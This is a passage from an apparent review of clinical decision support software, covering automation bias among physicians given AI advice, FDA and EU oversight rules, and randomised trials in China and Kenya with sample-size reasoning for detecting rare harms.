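Because the drug was fictitious, physicians had little medical knowledge to draw on. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) used ordinary diagnostic cases instead. Its 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

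Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians, chosen at random, were given the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

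| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages understate the effect of an individual error, because three of the six cases in the "errors" group had sound advice. If physicians did as well on those three cases as the other group did, they chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. That is still more than half, so they did not accept the errors blindly.

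But the trial had no group without advice, so we cannot tell how the physicians would have done alone. Some of the gap comes from losing correct advice. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, since everybody had taken it, but wrong advice still misled some physicians after 20 hours of training.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from.

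This result could mean that the doctors judged the advice on its merits and ignored the label, or that they deferred equally to both sources. Only their response to wrong advice would show which is true. Either way, telling doctors that a recommendation came from an AI may do little to make them check it more closely.

### What helps clinicians catch errors

Developers often rely on explanations. GoCom, MitPlan and the Dutch atrial fibrillation program all show doctors the reasons for their recommendations. Explanations have had mixed results. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies that found explanations can increase trust in the system but may also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

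Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a diagnostic experiment in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice noticeably more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that an expert can compare the AI's explanation with what they already know, but for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

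However, experience only partly protects clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
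|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated and made far more mistakes than a hospital would probably tolerate, so the percentages do not apply directly to practice. But the way the experiment built trust is realistic, because users of any system that is usually right have the same reason to stop checking it.

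How often physicians accept wrong recommendations may also depend on when they see them. In both experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw the AI's label before they decided, which is also the usual order in practice. Vinas and colleagues mention, but did not test, software that prompts physicians to enter their own opinion before it shows the AI's label. This takes time, and a physician who has committed to a plan may be slow to abandon it when the AI's label is right.

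Deciding before seeing a second opinion can help only if that opinion is independent. The Kenyan clinicians wrote their notes first, but GPT-4o read those notes and often endorsed the mistakes in them. A better system might record the doctor's plan, withhold it from the model, and then show the doctor where the model's recommendation differs. The doctor would need to check only the differences, but this would not catch errors that both had made.

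Adding a warning is cheaper than redesigning the software. In earlier work, people kept making an AI's mistakes after they stopped receiving its recommendations. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) tested whether warnings reduce this carry-over. People classified tissue samples with AI recommendations that were wrong for certain samples, then classified more samples without recommendations. Warning them about the risk of error reduced the carry-over. However, people who see a warning every day may stop reading it, as happens with drug alerts.

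Software could also show how uncertain it is, so that clinicians do not have to second-guess everything it produces. Lange, who published an engineering framework with colleagues in 2026, called for this in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), saying that disagreeing with a fluent system takes considerable mental effort during a busy shift.

That design argument is reasonable, but it is not a trial result. Stating uncertainty helps only if the stated uncertainty is higher when the software is wrong. A program can easily report that an allergy field is blank, but it cannot flag a rule whose threshold the programmers got wrong, because it applies that rule just as it applies a correct one. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, a confidence score would have helped only if it had been low for the false labels.

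### How the law relies on clinician review

US law relies on clinician review when it exempts some decision support from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, describes for developers how the agency interprets this law, but it is not binding. It replaced a version issued earlier the same month.

Some of the FDA's examples closely resemble the systems in this field, such as software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, using the patient's other diseases, age, sex and preferences. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software even if it offers only one recommendation, provided that this is the only clinically appropriate option, the software meets the other conditions, and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the plan. The FDA takes the same position on software that assigns patients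 with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway, but not on software that does this for acute back pain after an injury, because such patients may need immediate care.

To make review possible, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state which patients and users the software is for;
- list the data it needs and how good they must be;
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm;
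- show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The last item could prevent harm. When the veteran's prednisone was missing from the drug list, a notice that the list might be incomplete would have given staff a reason to look further.

In the guidance, the FDA also recognises automation bias and says that urgency makes it worse. It therefore does not accept that a clinician can independently review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance removed most of the language that made such software automatically fail a separate condition, which requires software to support a clinician's decision without directing it. The FDA now considers urgency mainly when judging whether independent review is possible, where it also considers how automated the software is.

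The experiments suggest that lack of time only partly explains why clinicians accept wrong recommendations. Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, nearly as long as a whole visit for Boyd's patient, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A plan that reconciles five diseases is much harder to verify than a reminder about one vaccine, so clinicians' review is probably weakest for the patients whose plans need the most adaptation.

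The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interpreting the output, disregarding it or stopping the system. It does not generally require a person to approve every output, so it is less demanding than Vinas and colleagues suggest when they summarise the Act as expecting people to validate or reject an AI's output in high-risk fields such as healthcare. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan.

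The Act, as adopted in 2024, required AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment to meet these duties from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. Under either date, most clinical decision support does not yet have to comply.

Whether a reviewer makes care safer depends on two rates. Let *r* be the share of recommendations that are right, *c* the share of wrong ones that the clinician corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that the clinician spoils by changing them. After review, the share of correct decisions is

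*r* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*) × *c*.

If clinicians correct 62% of wrong recommendations (the rough figure for *c* from Qazi's trial) and we assume they spoil 5% of good ones, their review raises accuracy to about 88% when the software is right 80% of the time, but lowers it to about 93% when the software is right 95% of the time. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, which they are not. Catching one aspirin swap could outweigh several unnecessary changes to routine advice.

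Medical Economics describes evidence that adding a human checker lowered performance on tasks where AI alone did better, although most of that evidence comes from simulated exams. It also mentions that doctors who used AI during colonoscopies became less skilled when working without it. A reviewer who loses skill by relying on the software will correct fewer of its errors over time.

Clinicians catch many errors and often have information about the patient that the software lacks, so the evidence supports using them as one safeguard among several, but not treating their signature as proof that a plan is safe. The FDA asks whether a clinician can review a recommendation, and suggests usability testing only in some cases. Neither its guidance nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A developer could measure that share before release by planting known errors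 in test cases, as Qazi's team did, and including a group of clinicians who work without the software.

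## Whether decision support improves care and patients' health

Clinicians reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, so we cannot judge from a system's accuracy alone whether it helps patients. To find out, researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians have the software with patients whose clinicians do not. They have run more than a hundred such trials, but most measured what doctors did rather than what happened to patients.

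### Three outcomes that can move apart

A trial can measure how often care agrees with the guideline, how often the decision was right for the patient, or how patients' health changed. Agreement is the easiest to measure because a computer can count it from the records. Judging decisions requires expert reviewers or prepared answers, as in GoCom's test on students. Measuring changes in health requires many patients and long follow-up, because most patients will do well or badly whatever the software recommends.

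An invented example shows how the three can diverge. A guideline recommends a drug for 1,000 patients, but 100 of them are exceptions who should not take it. The drug prevents one serious event for every 25 suitable patients who take it and causes one serious event for every five exceptions who take it.

| | No software | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable patients treated (of 900) | 700 | 800 | 750 |
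| Exceptions treated (of 100) | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Agreement with the guideline | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| Serious events, compared with no software | – | 4 fewer | 14 more |

System B has the highest agreement score but does the most harm. A doctor who decided correctly every time would score only 90%, because each justified exception counts as a failure. Researchers can exclude patients with a recorded reason against the drug, but unrecorded exceptions still count as failures.

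Agreement can also rise without affecting patients' health if the recommended step does little for them or the treatment misses its target, as it often did with Morris's insulin protocol.

### What trials of rule-based systems found

In the main summary of the evidence, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, 39% of patients got that care, so decision support would raise the figure to about 45%, still less than half.

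Gains varied widely between trials. In the top quarter, they ranged from 10 to 62 points, and Kwan and colleagues attribute 76% of the variation between trials to something other than chance. Systems that made doctors give a reason for refusing advice did better by 4.8 points (0.1 to 9.6), about half of what Arts and colleagues expected from the same feature. Trials in children showed much larger gains than the others. But even a model that included the best predictors explained almost none of the variation.

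In one comparison directly relevant to adapted plans, systems that combined two or more facts about the patient did only 0.9 points better than simpler ones on agreement with the software's recommendations, and the uncertainty range (−2.9 to 4.7) easily includes no difference. This is weak evidence against adaptation, because the trials also differed in many other ways, and a system that correctly advised against treating a patient who was an exception to the guideline might gain little on this measure.

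Only 30 trials reported clinical results as a share of patients, such as how many reached a blood pressure target, bled or died. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of results ranged from −0.7 to 1.9. An older review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, counted successful trials and found a similar gap between care and patients' results. Care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, and patients' results improved in 11 of the 36 that measured them.

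Much of the gap arises because treating a few more patients prevents even fewer events. If 58 more patients in every 1,000 get a treatment that prevents one event per 25 patients treated, the software prevents about two events per 1,000. That could be well worth the cost of a cheap program, but few trials are large enough to detect it.

Some later reviews report fewer deaths with decision support. *Effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcome* pooled five studies of acute kidney injury, with 30,791 patients, and found that decision support lowered the odds of death by 14% (odds ratio 0.86, 0.75 to 0.99). *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* found an odds ratio for death of 0.76 with software that helps doctors choose antibiotics, but the interval (0.57 to 1.01) just includes no effect. Results varied considerably between studies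 in both reviews. In the second, the studies also differed in design, and one that found more deaths had not adjusted for differences between its patients.

*Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* covers nine randomised trials in atrial fibrillation, with 25,573 patients. In the pooled results, the software did not significantly increase anticoagulant prescribing (risk ratio 1.06, 0.98 to 1.14), but strokes and other blockages caused by clots fell by 89% (17% to 99%). Anticoagulants prevent only about 60% of strokes, so a few extra prescriptions cannot explain a fall that large. The wide interval suggests that the result rests on very few events. Chance or other parts of the programmes are more likely explanations.

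None of these reviews looks separately at systems that run clinical guidelines. In *Effectiveness of Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Aksu, Gashi and colleagues (2026) plan to review the randomised trials of those systems, partly because it is often unclear from papers on decision support what the advice is based on.

### Fewer strokes in China

*Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) describes the most encouraging recent trial and reports results for 21,603 patients at 77 Chinese hospitals. All had just had a stroke caused by a blocked artery. At 38 of the hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatment. The other 39 gave their usual care.

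| | With software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended care delivered | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| New stroke, heart attack or vascular death within 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| The same within 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |

There was no significant increase in bleeding and no significant difference in disability or deaths from all causes. The first stroke probably caused most of the disability, and the software could not undo it.

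The size of the benefit is harder to explain. Per 1,000 patients, the published counts imply about 124 extra items of recommended care and about 10 fewer vascular events, or one event prevented for every 12 extra items. Few preventive treatments work that well within three months. The software may have improved something that the quality measure does not count, such as the choice of drug once doctors knew the cause of the stroke. The hospitals may also have differed in ways that randomising 77 of them did not even out. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* reports the researchers' warning that differences in care patterns and later outpatient treatment might have affected the findings.

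Even so, in this large randomised trial, treatment advice was followed by better health. The trial concerned one disease with well-tested treatments, where a system can do the most good by reminding doctors of the standard plan.

### The language model trial in Kenya

Penda Health's clinics in Kenya see patients with almost any complaint. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025, after the earlier review of GPT-4o's advice there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the model and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

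The tool had changed since the earlier review. Clinicians no longer had to press a button, because the model read the notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The model was now instructed to follow Kenyan guidelines. Clinicians could still ignore the tool.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

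Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), which instead points towards fewer failures with the model.

Both figures can be right, because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the model and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at clinics where a larger share of patients saw a clinician with the model, the raw totals will make the model look worse than it is.

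| Treatment failures | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| **Both clinics** | **70 of 4,000 (1.8%)** | **98 of 4,000 (2.5%)** |

The model does better in each clinic but worse overall. The trial's adjustment largely compares clinicians within the same clinic, and it also limits the influence of any one clinician with many failures. Without failure counts for each clinic, we can't tell how much of the reversal each of these features explains.

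The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit, because it corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the model, but the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 estimates are not independent. The team lost track of 61 patients in the model's group and 29 in the other. With about 100 failures in each group, a few unrecorded failures could shift the result.

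The more important reason Agweyu and colleagues give for the imprecision is that they designed the trial to detect a larger effect, a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. They also blame a lower failure rate than they expected, but the rate in the control group was 2%, as they had planned for.

### Better plans on paper

Reviewers also graded 2,000 of the consultations. With the model, the odds of a better rating were 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the quality of care improved.

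Some of the improvement could be in the records rather than the treatment, because the reviewers graded what clinicians had written, and the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the notes. More specific measures showed little sign that clinicians with the model were more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it, though the estimates are imprecise. However, these clinicians spent about 15 US cents less per patient on antibiotics, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

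The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, which the model issued when it detected a critical problem in the notes. The panel rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of their decisions unjustified.

Clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they followed at least part of it in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions. The seven-in-ten figure therefore doesn't mean that they ignored good advice that often. Many probably took one suggestion, such as a change of drug, and left out another that the panel thought essential.

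The result still differs sharply from the one in Chicago, where a panel accepted most of the reasons that doctors recorded, but the Kenyan sample includes urgent warnings whether or not the clinician had a reason. Clinicians may also have known things they didn't record in the notes. Even so, much of the model's useful advice evidently did not change care, which would reduce any effect on health. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a newer model's effect would also be reduced if clinicians used only part of its advice.

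### Whether the model was safe

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, none of which independent reviewers attributed to the model. In total, 14 patients with the model and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.30 to 1.94). The data are therefore compatible with the model greatly reducing the odds of death or admission, or nearly doubling them.

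The paper's abstract calls the model's assistance safe, but its discussion warns readers not to treat the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. The discussion's wording fits the numbers better. Two academics advised the team that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

The patients also differed from those who most need an adapted plan. The trial excluded planned visits such as routine check-ups, and only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the analysis (1.5%) were over 55, so it included almost no one like Boyd's 79-year-old patient.

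Decision support for people with several diseases has even less evidence behind it. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* (Fraccaro, Arguello Casteleiro and colleagues, 2015) found 20 studies of such systems, but no rigorous evaluation of whether any of them worked. A later European project, C3-Cloud, reconciled guidelines for diabetes, heart failure, kidney failure and depression, and tried its software in Spain, Sweden and the UK. *An Integrated Care Platform System (C3-Cloud) for Care Planning, Decision Support* (von Tottleben, Grinyer and colleagues, 2022) explains that the trial measured whether people found the system acceptable and how much health care they used. The trial was not designed to show whether they became healthier, and the pandemic limited its final phases.

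### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose that a system handles 1% of patients badly because they are exceptions. Their risk of serious harm is 5% under usual care and 10% with the software, while everyone else's risk is 2% either way. A group as large as the one that had the model in Kenya would include about 47 exceptions. Two or three more of them would suffer serious harm with the software than under usual care, and nobody would notice the increase among roughly 100 other cases of serious harm.

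A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = *D* × 7.85 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²,

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the overall risks without and with the software. The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. *D* allows for the fact that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and the Kenyan team set it at 1.5. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, close to the Kenyan estimate, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in total.

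For the exceptions, the doubled risk almost disappears in the average. With 1% of patients affected, overall risk rises only from 2.03% to 2.08%.

| Share of patients who are exceptions | Size of a trial that enrols everyone | Patients to screen for a trial of exceptions only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47,000 | 13,000 |
| 1% | 3.8 million | 130,000 |
| 0.1% | 370 million | 1.3 million |

The trial in the middle row would need about three times as many patients as all the trials in Kwan's analysis together. If exceptions are ten times rarer, the trial must be roughly a hundred times larger, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

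Even these numbers apply only if the software does nothing for ordinary patients. If it lowered their risk by 0.05 percentage points, the benefit would cancel the harm to the 1%, and a comparison of the overall averages would show no difference, however many patients were included.

### Designs that could find the harm

A trial that enrols only the exceptions needs about 1,300 patients under the same assumptions, however rare the exceptions are. The main difficulty is finding them, but software could search the records of many hospitals for patients with, for example, both kidney disease and a history of fainting. A very large trial could instead specify such groups in advance and analyse them separately. Its results would be stronger evidence than results from a group chosen afterwards, as in CLOVERS.

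Trials can also measure medical errors, which are more common than deaths, so the trials can be much smaller. *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*, by the MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup, describes a planned randomised trial of a language model in intensive care. It aims to enrol 1,000 patients, with medical errors as the main outcome. This outcome measures the quality of decisions rather than patients' health, and somebody still has to judge which errors matter.

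Developers can also run a system in "shadow mode", where it produces advice that the treating doctors never see. *Real-time prospective (shadow mode) validation of an AI-based clinical decision support system* describes such a study at three stroke centres. A researcher enters each patient's data as care proceeds, and the software predicts the patient's outcome under four treatment strategies. If a system tested this way recommended treatment, reviewers could focus on the cases where its plan differed from the doctor's.

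Shadow mode exposes nobody to bad advice, but it cannot show whether clinicians would have caught the mistakes. If reviewers check *n* recommendations for exceptional patients and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous recommendations could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% interval). For 300 recommendations, that is 1 in 100.

Once a system is in use, investigators can compare the advice given for patients who came to harm with the advice given for similar patients who did not. For rare events, this is far more efficient than following every patient. The Kenyan reviewers examined each death and hospital admission, but without a comparison group it is hard to recognise harm from something the software failed to mention.

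A trial of exceptions can enrol only patients whose exceptions someone has already anticipated. Shadow mode and investigations of patient harm don't require exceptions to be listed in advance, so they can also reveal unforeseen ones, although an investigation can begin only after a patient has been harmed.
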